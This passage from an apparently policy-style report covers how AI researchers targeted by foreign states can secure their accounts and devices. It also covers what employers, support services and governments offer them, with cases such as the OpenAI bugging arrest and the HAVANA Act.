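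Signal and WhatsApp let users link a second device, such as a laptop, to their account, and attackers can exploit this. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Warns of Rising Global Campaigns Targeting Secure Messaging Apps*, Google's analysts saw Russia-aligned hackers link their own devices to victims' Signal accounts and read messages as they arrived. The encryption still worked, but it didn't keep the hackers out because Signal treated their devices as the victims' own.

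Some email providers offer stricter settings that close several of these gaps. Google's Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or security key and allows only verified outside apps to see sensitive data. According to Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program*, enrolling also cancels existing app-specific passwords and blocks programs that use them. This would probably have defeated the method used on Giles. The main drawback is that someone who loses her keys may wait several days to get back into her account.

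### A routine for one researcher

The following steps are listed roughly from most to least valuable, assuming the researcher sees no sign of immediate danger. If somebody is following her, she should get to safety and call the police before changing any settings.

A researcher should secure her main personal email account first, because it can be used to reset the passwords on most of her other accounts. She should turn on the provider's strictest protection and register two security keys or passkeys, keeping one away from home. She should then remove any app-specific passwords, third-party apps and forwarding rules she doesn't recognise. If her address uses her own domain, as many academics' do, she also needs to protect the account she uses to manage the domain, since anyone who controls that account can redirect her mail.

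The researcher should next protect her phone number against SIM swaps, in which a criminal persuades the phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card and then receives the victim's calls and texted codes. *What To Do If You've Been Doxed Or Placed On A Watchlist*, a guide from the American free-expression group PEN America, recommends adding a PIN to the phone account. The large American phone companies also let customers lock their numbers against such transfers. She should stop using texted codes wherever a service offers a more secure option.

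Recovery contacts are easy to forget. A researcher may have set up her email account fifteen years ago and listed a university address she can no longer open, or her brother's phone, for account recovery. An attacker needs to compromise only the weakest of these, so each recovery account should have the same protection as the main one. She should keep printed recovery codes in a safe place.

Automatic updates give her devices the most protection for the least effort. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting on Apple devices, makes them harder to hack by switching off some features. NCSC's *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) recommends it for people whom sophisticated attackers might target. She should also check the list of linked devices in her messaging apps every month or so. If she runs code from a recruiter at all, she should do so on a separate machine with nothing valuable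 on it.

She can freeze her credit, which stops most lenders from opening new accounts in her name. This would block malicious loans like those imagined earlier, but she has to lift the freeze before borrowing herself. It doesn't prevent theft from her existing accounts. British residents can pay £30 for two years of a similar but weaker protection that prompts lenders to make extra identity checks, described in Cifas' *I want to apply for protective registration*. *Protect information about you*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), suggests using a separate debit or prepaid card for online shopping.

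Removing public personal data takes longer and achieves less. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details, publish many Americans' home addresses. A researcher can ask each broker to delete hers or pay a service to do it, but PEN America warns that results may take four to six weeks. Deletion makes casual harassment harder, but it wouldn't stop someone from following her home from the office, as prosecutors say Igor D'iu did to a Palantir employee.

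A researcher should also consider her old private messages. In April 2026 an administrator of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, which warned users not to keep highly sensitive information in the site's private messages or drafts. In the comments, one reader wanted the site to delete old messages because a leak can't be undone. Another participant put the chance that anyone would publish them below 5 per cent. That estimate shouldn't much reassure someone whom a state is targeting, because the state might read the messages without publishing them.

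Finally, a researcher should make a habit of checking the sender's identity through a second channel before she acts on an unexpected request. She could use a phone number she already had or ask a colleague who knows the person. PEN America suggests looking strangers up online, but this only shows that a person by that name exists. For example, hackers wrote an email in the name of Lynne Parker, a real former White House official whom an online search would have found. Official-looking addresses in the cc line don't confirm the sender's identity either, as Giles discovered.

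The first three steps probably take an evening and require buying two security keys. Those steps alone address the most likely way of losing an account.

### Partners, parents and conferences

A researcher's partner may share her photo albums, phone contract and home devices, so an attacker can learn a lot about her through the partner's account. Google's *Common questions about Advanced Protection Program* suggests that people at high risk consider enrolling family members too. For a partner or parent who finds this too much trouble, a passkey on the main email account and a PIN on the phone account are a reasonable minimum. The family can also agree on a question that an impostor couldn't answer, in case a caller imitates a relative's voice.

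A researcher's parents who live under the government in question need different advice. Better passwords won't protect them from a police visit, and installing a foreign encrypted app may draw attention to them. It is probably more useful for them to agree beforehand to tell her about any visit. Jiang Shengda's parents put off doing so for months. She can also avoid telling them things about her work that they would have to conceal.

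*Safeguarding Academia*, published by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center in August 2025, advises researchers attending conferences abroad to decide in advance what they will and won't discuss, and to notice who wants further contact. It recommends carrying a different phone and using a different email account where possible, and removing sensitive data from any laptop they take. It also tells travellers to "enable device decryption", presumably a mistake for encryption, since decrypting a laptop would leave its data readable if it were stolen.

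NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals* adds that travellers should use mobile data instead of hotel or airport Wi-Fi, and should never plug in a memory stick of unknown origin. It also warns against public USB charging points. There is little public evidence that attackers use them, but a power bank is a cheap way to avoid the risk.

A traveller with a clean phone still has to sign in to her accounts, so she needs to take a security key and leave the spare at home. She should test signing in on that phone with the key before she flies, because if she is locked out of her email in a foreign city, she may be tempted to accept help from the first person who offers it.

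### Official offers and who can use them

*Safeguarding Academia* is advice for American universities rather than a service. It names AI among the fields in which China tries to recruit experts and describes recruitment approaches that an AI researcher might recognise. In one case, a South Korean consulting firm that turned out to be a front for China's army offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients. The centre tells researchers to report suspicious contacts to their university's research security office or the local FBI office. The advice isn't written for staff of private AI companies, but they can follow most of it.

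CISA (2024) wrote its guidance for "highly targeted" individuals, whom it defined as people in senior government or political positions. That definition excludes nearly all AI staff, but they can still follow the guidance.

Britain goes further by offering services to individuals. One alerts people if the NCSC detects malicious activity on their personal accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Expands Election Cybersecurity to Safeguard Candidates and Officials*. Another, Personal Internet Protection, routes a phone's requests for web addresses through a server that blocks known malicious sites. The Record's *GCHQ to protect UK election candidates' phones from cyberattacks* (2024) reports that the block list draws on secret intelligence, which an individual could not get elsewhere. But the list is unlikely to include a site that hackers have just set up to target one person.

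The NCSC's 2024 list of high-risk individuals covers politics, academia, journalism and law, so it includes an AI researcher at a British university but not an engineer at a company. In an alert about messaging apps, NCSC (2026) used a broader definition that includes anyone whose work gives them access to, or influence over, sensitive information that attackers might want. Many company engineers fit that definition, but it is less certain that the NCSC would accept them as high-risk. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence services* shows that most of the equivalent protection for organisations is open only to the public sector, so a private AI company would have to buy its own.

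Technology companies' programmes are easier to join. Google recommends Advanced Protection to anyone whose account holds valuable files or sensitive information. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) lists researchers among the intended users of its stricter ChatGPT setting. A ChatGPT account may contain questions about someone's health or marriage, so it can be as useful to a blackmailer as an email account.

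OpenAI's setting disables passwords and recovery by email or text. A user who loses her keys must enter a recovery code and then wait 48 hours. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* warns that a user who also loses the codes may lose the account permanently. From June 2026 the company required the setting for individuals who use its most capable models for cyber security work. From September they also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* by Yubico, which sells such keys.

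Meta's *WhatsApp Strict Account Settings* (2026) describes a similar option for people, such as journalists and public figures, who may face rare and sophisticated attacks.

| Offer | Intended users | Does it cover AI staff? |
|---|---|---|
| *Safeguarding Academia* (US) | Universities | University researchers, yes; company staff can follow the advice |
| CISA's mobile guidance (US) | Senior officials and politicians | No, but anyone can follow it |
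| NCSC services for individuals (UK) | People in politics, academia, journalism and law, and perhaps others with sensitive information | University researchers, yes; company staff, unclear |
| New Zealand's guidance | Prominent people, including academics in "advanced research", and anyone worried about state hackers | Yes |
| Google Advanced Protection | Anyone at high risk; work accounts need an administrator's approval | Yes |
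| OpenAI Advanced Account Security | Holders of personal ChatGPT accounts in supported regions | Yes, but not for company-managed accounts |
| WhatsApp Strict Account Settings | People at risk of sophisticated attacks | Not named, but some fit the description |

The largest gap in government help is for company engineers. They may know more of what a foreign state wants than most of the professors and parliamentary candidates covered by the British list. Many of their employers' defences also do not cover their personal accounts. Google's free programme fills much of this gap, but only for people who have heard of it and decide they are at risk.

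### Blame and suspicion

Critics of security training argue, with some justification, that it makes victims responsible for crimes against them. A company that teaches its staff to spot phishing and then disciplines those who click is treating people deceived by professionals as careless. In San Diego, disciplining everyone who clicked would have meant punishing more than half of the workforce, and the organisation assured employees that their results wouldn't affect their jobs.

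The emotional harm is less clear. Ho and colleagues cite some studies in which fake phishing emails caused stress and fatigue, and others in which employees said they liked the emails. The favourable answers came from voluntary interviews, which people who resented the exercise may have avoided.

Shame also puts others at risk, because people who are embarrassed about a hacked account, as some of Giles's contacts were, may not warn them. The NCSC tells people who have clicked on something not to panic and to report it to their employer's IT staff, even if it happened on a personal device. That is good advice, but staff will follow it only if nobody gets into trouble for reporting.

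Account protection can also shift blame onto the researcher. OpenAI tells users that they take on more responsibility for recovering their accounts under its stricter setting. NPSA's *Personal Safety and Security for High-Risk Individuals* tells people at risk that they have a responsibility for their own safety, though it also says that organisations have an obligation to manage risks to their staff. A checklist like the one above is useful to a researcher before any harassment, but afterwards it makes it easy for her employer to ask why she hadn't removed her address from a broker's website.

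The other objection is that training makes staff suspicious of foreign colleagues. *Safeguarding Academia* states that the concern lies with China's government and "not the Chinese people or Chinese Americans". Two of its longest cases also involve American professors, James Lewis and Charles Lieber, who concealed their dealings with Chinese institutions. But its warning signs include unsolicited requests for papers, invitations to conferences and acquaintances who take an unusual interest in someone's work. These are routine for most academics and nearly always innocent. If staff notice them mainly in Chinese colleagues, they will file many false reports about one group.

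People taught to be wary of foreigners will also miss real attacks. The hackers who approached AI policy experts posed as an Anthropic employee and well-known Americans, and the person who deceived Giles claimed to work for the State Department. Someone with that training might have trusted all of them.

Security training does less damage if it teaches staff to be wary of certain requests rather than certain people. Staff can learn to stop when anyone asks for a login code, wants to move a conversation off work channels, or offers good money for vaguely described work that must be kept secret. A researcher who checks every such request through a second channel, including those from her own manager, does not insult anyone. Passkeys also protect against fake login pages without requiring staff to judge who is trustworthy.

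## Support from employers and independent services

By late 2026, the leading AI companies were spending heavily to protect their secrets from foreign states, but they had said far less publicly about how they would help an engineer a state was trying to intimidate.

### Former spies, turnstiles and vetting

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chip company Nvidia had hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

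OpenAI and Anthropic have both brought in people from government. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The company's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

The companies have also restricted access to parts of their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off certain areas. Wilkins, in the online magazine Futurism, also describes fingerprint locks there. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

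Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and runs an insider-risk programme. Such programmes are meant to detect staff who may leak or steal, including those under outside pressure. Job advertisements suggest what this work involves. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about them, says OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and an American security clearance to piece together evidence from computer logs, access records and interviews. In early 2024 OpenAI had asked for three years' experience for a similar but more junior post.

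These efforts have not made the companies secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* says that security reviews rated both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. The original official account, the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), summarises a criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

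ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how OpenAI traced the device. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere had filmed the employee, Alfozan, nearby about half a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The company fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

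Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

The suspicion of a Saudi role rests on the former OpenAI engineer's contacts and travel plans. Prosecutors allege that he was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought business-class tickets home for the engineer's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. That offer is weak evidence of spying, because Saudi consulates have also paid bail for citizens accused of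 ordinary crimes.

Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail because he thought him likely to flee. On 24 November, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying. However, the director of national intelligence had spoken of "foreign threats" when the government announced the arrest.

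If the accusation in the OpenAI bugging case is true, the company was the victim, and nobody harassed a researcher. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), outside experts argue that to protect their secrets, AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

### Protecting secrets and protecting people

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it takes protecting its "technology, data and people" seriously, but most of the known measures protect technology and data. Turnstiles can keep unauthorised colleagues away from a server, but they don't protect an engineer from someone watching their house from a car. Some measures also protect people, as when a security team recognises a phishing campaign and warns those who received the emails, which OpenAI's team did in 2024.

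Other measures can make things worse for the target. Huxiu reports that security officers recommend checking employees' social ties and finances, and even using lie detectors, which American law stops most private employers from requiring of job applicants. If a foreign service takes out loans in an engineer's name to wear her down, an investigator who finds the debts may see a motive to sell secrets. Messages from officials in her home country look just as suspicious, even if she is not working for them and they are threatening her brother.

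Protecting a company's secrets can also fail to protect the researcher. The quickest way to protect model weights from a coerced employee is to remove her access, and perhaps dismiss her. This secures the weights, but if the harasser wanted her out of the field, the company has helped to bring that about.

### What a support service would contain

A support service should begin with a single confidential caseworker, so that a frightened person doesn't have to repeat her story to the security team, the bank and a doctor. The caseworker would keep the log of events and call in other help.

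An outside specialist would examine the researcher's devices, because her employer's own staff might read her medical letters or her messages to a rival company's recruiter. The specialist should report to her and give the employer only technical details, such as the address of a malicious server. She should not reset her phone before the examination, since that may destroy the evidence.

Repairing the damage from identity fraud is mostly paperwork, but it can take months. In the United States, a victim who files an identity-theft report can require credit agencies to block the fraudulent entries within four business days of receiving the necessary documents. She still has to deal with each lender. A caseworker could do most of this work for her.

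A targeted researcher needs a lawyer who represents her. A company's lawyer represents the company, which can decide to disclose what she told the lawyer. An employer can pay for an independent lawyer without becoming the client, provided the agreement makes this clear.

Counselling for harassed researchers should come from clinicians who have treated stalking victims. A clinician without that experience may assume that a researcher's fear is the whole problem, or accept every suspicion the researcher has.

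Relatives who live with a targeted researcher may need the same device checks and counselling as the researcher. A service can do much less for parents living under the harassing government. It can pay for an immigration lawyer, help the family agree on what to say to visiting officers, and keep a dated record of the visits.

Paid leave gives the targeted researcher time for all this. AI companies should let her shares keep vesting during leave as well as paying her salary, because much of their staff's pay is in shares that vest only if they stay.

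Journalists and activists can already get parts of this service. PEN America lists organisations that give direct help, including the Committee to Protect Journalists, the International Women's Media Foundation and the anti-harassment group Right To Be, whose Expert Voices Together programme also accepts scholars. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press runs a legal hotline. Access Now, a digital rights group, runs a 24-hour helpline for activists and journalists whose accounts or devices may have been attacked.

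| Part of the service | What journalists or activists can already use | Main gap for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential contact | Expert Voices Together | Company engineers may not qualify |
| Device examination | Access Now's helpline; Citizen Lab in some cases | Meant for civil society |
| Fraud repair | General identity-theft services | Little experience of fraud meant to intimidate |
| Legal help | The Reporters Committee's hotline | For journalists |
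| Counselling | Stalking charities and private clinicians | Few know both stalking and state harassment |
| Help for relatives | Some exile groups | Very little help for families still at home |
| Paid leave | IWMF's emergency funds, in part | A grant doesn't protect a job |

These bodies do not appear to publish how many AI researchers ask them for help. The threats reported by Doe and Whittaker's respondents suggest that security researchers and journalists need it fairly often. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent quoted by Ma, says that demand for experienced security staff exceeds supply. If so, a charity hiring them would be competing with companies that pay $500,000.

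Existing services may also expect harassment to end sooner than it does when a state directs it. PEN America says that after a person's home address is published, the abuse is usually most intense for three to seven days. Police visited Jiang Shengda's parents for months, however, so a service for AI researchers would have to keep cases open much longer.

### Why a target may not tell her employer

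Suppose an engineer expects to earn $1 million over the next two years and thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that she would lose her job for reporting foreign pressure. Her expected loss from reporting is $150,000. If she values the company's help at $20,000, she will stay silent unless that chance falls below 2 per cent. The example uses invented numbers and leaves out her loyalty to colleagues and the risk that the secret comes out later, but it shows why a kind message from the human resources department does little to encourage reporting.

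Other losses are harder to price. A foreign engineer on an American H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States, possibly for the country whose officials are threatening her. A few AI staff hold government security clearances and may also fear losing them.

American security clearance rules treat vulnerability to foreign coercion as a concern, but count prompt reporting of threats in the person's favour. They also say that officials may not draw a negative conclusion solely because someone has had counselling. An AI company could adopt both rules.

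An engineer whose brother is in danger may soon give in to the people threatening him, and an employer that leaves her with full access to model weights puts other people's safety at risk. The company therefore can't honestly promise her that nothing will change, but it can promise that she won't lose pay, shares or standing while her access is reduced, and that someone will review the restriction by a fixed date.

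Her colleagues might still notice and gossip. Many banks require staff in sensitive posts to take two consecutive weeks off each year, without access to their accounts, because frauds tend to be discovered when the culprit is away. If an AI company required the same leave for everyone with access to weights, a target's absence would stand out less.

### Who should take the report

The simplest remedy is a separate reporting line inside the company, perhaps to a welfare officer who doesn't work for the security chief. It is cheap and quick, and the officer can arrange leave the same day. But the officer and the investigators have the same employer, so a worried engineer may doubt the officer's independence, particularly if their offices are on the same corridor.

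A separate reporting line also matters when the target is the boss. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets were compromised. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that staff need a way to intervene when an executive won't listen. A direct line to the board would let them do so.

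A promise of no penalty addresses the fear of punishment more directly, but it is hard to decide what the promise should cover. If it covers only people who have done nothing wrong, it doesn't help an engineer who is being blackmailed over a small improper favour. If it covers everything, a thief who expects to be caught can claim that someone threatened him. A reasonable compromise would protect employees who promptly report minor breaches, but not those who deliberately transfer weights or other major secrets, unless there is evidence of duress.

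American aviation has a similar arrangement. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976, NASA has received the reports instead and removed the names. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. Pilots and other aviation staff have since filed more than two million reports, which suggests that combining an outside recipient with limited protection from penalties works well. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot's mistake is normally over when she reports it, while the pressure on an engineer continues and her employer may need to know her name.

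An outside provider would therefore need a written rule about when it tells the company what an employee has said. The rule might allow this only if the employee consents, or if the provider believes that someone is about to get hurt or that model weights are about to be stolen. The employee should see the rule before she says anything. The provider should also not report how many people in a small team have used it, because a manager could guess who they were.

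A provider that depends on one company for funding may be reluctant to annoy it, so several AI companies could pay into a common fund that none of them controls. Of these remedies, an outside provider backed by a no-penalty promise looks strongest for a first conversation. An internal officer is still necessary afterwards, because no outsider can change an engineer's access or ensure that she keeps receiving her salary.

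### Researchers without a large employer

Independent researchers have no employer that could punish or help them. They may be doctoral students, policy analysts at five-person institutes or people who test models on small grants.

*How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a one-sided account of a threat its author reports receiving from the leader of a frontier AI company, not from a state. Several large law firms turned the author down because, the author says, an executive from the company had already consulted them, which created a conflict of interest. A smaller firm took the case. The author was living on savings at the time and found that bodyguards cost a low four-figure sum per day.

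The author co-founded More Light, a non-profit that is assembling lawyers, therapists and security experts for people who hold AI companies to account. Its network could also help someone whom a government is harassing, although that isn't its purpose. But the guide encourages people to act without waiting for proof and casts suspicion on nearly everyone. A service run that way could reinforce a false belief unless it had someone whose job was to look for ordinary explanations.

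Funders could pay for a shared service for independent researchers. If 1,000 researchers were eligible, 2 per cent of them needed help in a given year, and an average case cost $30,000, the service would cost $600,000 a year. That equals the salaries of three counterintelligence hires at the bottom of the usual range. Costs would vary between cases, and one that required weeks of physical protection could use a tenth of the budget.

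### Havana syndrome and help before attribution

The American government has had to decide whether to help people before it knew who, if anyone, had harmed them. From late 2016, diplomats and intelligence officers in Havana reported strange sounds or pressure in the head, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble concentrating. Staff in other countries later described similar episodes, which became known as Havana syndrome.

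Official bodies have disagreed about the cause. In December 2020, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences judged pulsed radio-frequency energy the most plausible of the mechanisms it had considered for the most distinctive cases. But in March 2023, most of the seven intelligence agencies in a joint review thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. A year later, researchers at the National Institutes of Health found no consistent brain injury on patients' scans, though the patients had more fatigue, depression and post-traumatic stress than the comparison group.

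The disagreement then widened. In December 2024 a House intelligence subcommittee called it increasingly likely that a foreign adversary was behind some of the incidents. In a new assessment the following month, five of the seven intelligence agencies still judged this "very unlikely". The sixth saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype on a small number of people. The seventh saw the same chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these incidents. In January 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon had been testing a device, acquired in an undercover operation, that emits pulsed radio waves. The existence of such a device makes an attack more plausible but doesn't show that anyone used one on a diplomat.

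The HAVANA Act, which passed without opposition and became law in October 2021, allows the CIA, the State Department and other agencies to compensate staff for certain brain injuries. Congress passed it before the cause of the injuries had been established. Under the State Department's 2022 rules, a specialist doctor must certify the injury, for instance new and disabling neurological symptoms that required at least a year of treatment. The injury must also be connected with a hostile act or another incident that the secretary of state designates, but the claimant doesn't have to show who caused it. In 2022 the single payment was about $140,000, or $187,000 for people who met stricter tests, such as needing a full-time carer.

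If compensation had depended on attribution, these people would still be waiting for it a decade after the first cases. Some payments have probably gone to people whose illness had an ordinary cause, but those people were still ill, and the doctor's certificate limits the cost of such errors.

Medical care was less separate from the dispute over the cause. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2024 that many CIA staff had faced delays and obstacles to treatment. That year NIH stopped its research after an internal review found that people had been coerced into taking part, though not by NIH. Former CIA officers said the CIA had made participation a condition of treatment. An AI company could make the same mistake by offering counselling only to staff who let its investigators search their phones.

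Official alarm may also have made matters worse. Once governments told staff to watch for attacks, some people may have blamed an enemy for an inner-ear infection or a migraine. This is a reason to offer help without assuming a cause. The HAVANA Act's full title refers to "neurological attacks", which isn't neutral, although its payments don't require proof of an attack.

Most harassed AI researchers can't use the Act because they don't work for the government, and few would have a qualifying injury. But a company or shared fund could adopt its method of basing help on harm that someone can verify, such as a stolen account, a forged loan or a clinician's diagnosis. More expensive help should require more evidence. At $2,000 a day, a month of bodyguards costs $60,000, so a fund would first want an independent assessor to confirm that the danger is credible. The assessor can do that without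 knowing who is behind the harassment.

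## Government protection, criminal law and counterintelligence

A company can give a harassed engineer paid leave and a lawyer, but only a government can arrest the man outside her house or let her parents into the country. However, governments designed most of their tools to stop assassins, catch spies or protect exiled dissidents, and these tools fit poorly when an engineer gets strange calls and finds loans taken out in her name.

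### Frazier's four proposals

Frazier made the best-known proposals for protecting AI staff in July 2025, shortly after Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists. His most ambitious idea is a voluntary programme modelled on American witness protection. The US Marshals Service guards witnesses and their dependants around the clock, usually gives them new identities and often relocates them. Frazier doubts AI experts would change their names. He suggests that someone who works remotely from a rural area might move to a city with more police, though he admits gathering experts in a few cities would make them easier to find.

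Frazier puts the cost of protecting one witness at just over $80,000 a year, at which rate protecting 100 researchers would cost about $8 million a year. But witnesses are cheaper to protect because few people know who they are. A researcher who publishes under her own name would need guards, and at $2,000 a day they would cost $730,000 a year, about nine times as much. Frazier accepts that well-known people would cost more to protect, but argues that their market value, which he puts above nine figures, justifies the expense. That seems a better argument for making their employers pay than for making the government pay.

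He does not specify who would qualify. The experts he names are mostly founders and chief executives, and he notes that some of them may already have bodyguards. The known phishing campaigns targeted policy analysts and ordinary employees, whom a programme for famous people would miss. A wider programme would need a list of the most valuable AI staff, which a foreign intelligence service would want. The American government has lost such records before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen personnel and background-check data on more than 21 million people.

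Relocation would do little to stop low-level harassment. If an engineer moves to another city, harassers can still put pressure on her father in Beijing or damage her credit record, and she may lose the daily company of colleagues who believe her. Relocation is better reserved for people facing a credible threat of violence. A researcher whose testimony against a foreign agent puts her in danger might already qualify for the ordinary witness programme.

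Frazier also suggests subsidising AI companies that improve their staff's protection. He thinks this would raise far fewer civil liberties concerns, and that companies might start to compete for staff by offering better protection. But leading AI companies already pay counterintelligence staff up to $500,000 a year, and they might use the subsidy for guards they would have hired anyway. The money would do more for universities and small institutes. For example, protecting 100 anonymous witnesses for a year would cost $8 million, which could fund the shared service for independent researchers for about 13 years at $600,000 a year.

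The cheapest of his proposals, and the best suited to countering low-level harassment, is a channel through which AI companies would tell the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security about planned trips abroad, worrying emails and suspicious events. An odd approach to one engineer means little, but an agency that hears of the same approach from three companies may recognise a campaign. The agencies would have to send warnings back, or companies would soon stop reporting. Later that month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, but the proposal dealt with attacks on computer systems rather than on staff.

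Finally, Frazier wants international law to clarify when AI experts count as civilians in a war. Armies may not attack civilians unless those civilians take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about how this rule applies to scientists. Frazier cites a 1989 memo by Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, as finding that killing civilian weapons scientists would breach American limits on assassination. But Parks also wrote that civilians on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could lawfully have been attacked. Clearer rules would cost little, but they might confirm that engineers with military contracts are legitimate targets, and they would not address harassment in peacetime.

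### When an agency has to warn someone

A defensive briefing is a security service's warning to a person or organisation that a foreign state is targeting them. Around 2015, the FBI warned the congressman Eric Swalwell about Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese agent who had helped raise money for his campaign, and he broke off contact. Such a briefing would suit many AI researchers because it can come before anyone has committed a crime. But the FBI decides whether to give one, and it may prefer to keep watching the suspected spy.

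American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn, but only in extreme cases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Duty to Warn*, a directive issued in 2015, applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, kidnapping or serious bodily injury. An injury is serious only if it creates a substantial risk of death or causes serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. The duty protects foreigners as well as Americans, so in principle it covers an engineer's relatives abroad.

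An agency can waive the duty to warn if the person already knows of the threat, or if a warning would unduly endanger sources, methods or operations. The official who grants the waiver should not be the one who judged the threat credible, and agencies should give the warning if they are unsure whether a threat is serious enough. But the directive gives the person at risk no right enforceable in court.

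It is also hard to find out afterwards whether an agency met its duty. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute sued to learn whether American agencies had known of a threat to him. In 2021 an appeals court allowed the agencies to refuse to say whether they had any records on the matter. A later statute helps a little with coordination by requiring the head of an agency that warns an American inside the United States to notify the FBI's director immediately, and the FBI to keep a record of the notice, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American laws.

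An agency that learned of a plan to ruin an engineer's reputation, empty her bank account and question her parents every week would have no duty under this directive to tell her. The government could create a second, weaker duty to warn people about sustained harassment, with the same waivers. Agencies would object that they see far more phishing than kidnapping plots, but they could limit the duty to cases where they have specific evidence that a state has singled someone out for intimidation.

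### What American prosecutors can charge

Prosecutors often use section 951 of the federal criminal code to charge people who secretly act for another government. PolicyRisk's *Agents of foreign governments* explains that it is a crime to agree to work in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the attorney general. The maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors must prove the agent's link to the foreign government, but not that the agent stole a secret or frightened anyone.

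The federal stalking law is often the more useful one for a harassed engineer, because prosecutors do not have to prove that a government was involved. It covers anyone who commits at least two acts against a person with intent to injure, harass or intimidate, if those acts cause substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of serious harm. The stalker must also have crossed a border or used something like the mail or the internet. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

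Prosecutors can use both, as they did against Igor D'iu. A Brooklyn jury convicted Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant, under both laws in 2023 for helping China pressure a former official living in New Jersey. McMahon said he believed he was working for a company that wanted its money back. He received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in November 2025.

| What happens | American criminal law that may apply | Must intelligence agencies warn her? |
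|---|---|---|
| Hackers abroad break into her email | Computer crime laws, though the hackers may never face trial | No |
| Someone takes out loans in her name | Identity theft law, and stalking law if the aim is to torment her | No |
| A man follows her home repeatedly | Stalking law, and section 951 if he works for a government | Only if an agency knows he means to kill, kidnap or seriously injure her |
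| Police in Beijing question her father | Possibly extortion law, but the officers are out of reach | Only if they plan serious violence |
| A foreign agent plans to kidnap her | Conspiracy to kidnap | Yes, unless the agency waives the duty |

These laws are much less useful against people abroad, but prosecutors can still disrupt foreign operations. In June 2026, the Justice Department (2026) disabled 13 websites that it said were backed by suspected Chinese agents seeking sensitive information. Seizing a website disrupts one method, but the people behind it can develop another.

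Enforcement also depends on politics. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on her first day in office. She also told prosecutors to limit foreign-agent charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. D'iu's alleged work fits that description. The alleged work of a Chinese woman charged on 1 December 2026 may fit it too, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). Someone paid only to spread lies about a researcher might break section 951 without meeting Bondi's standard for charges.

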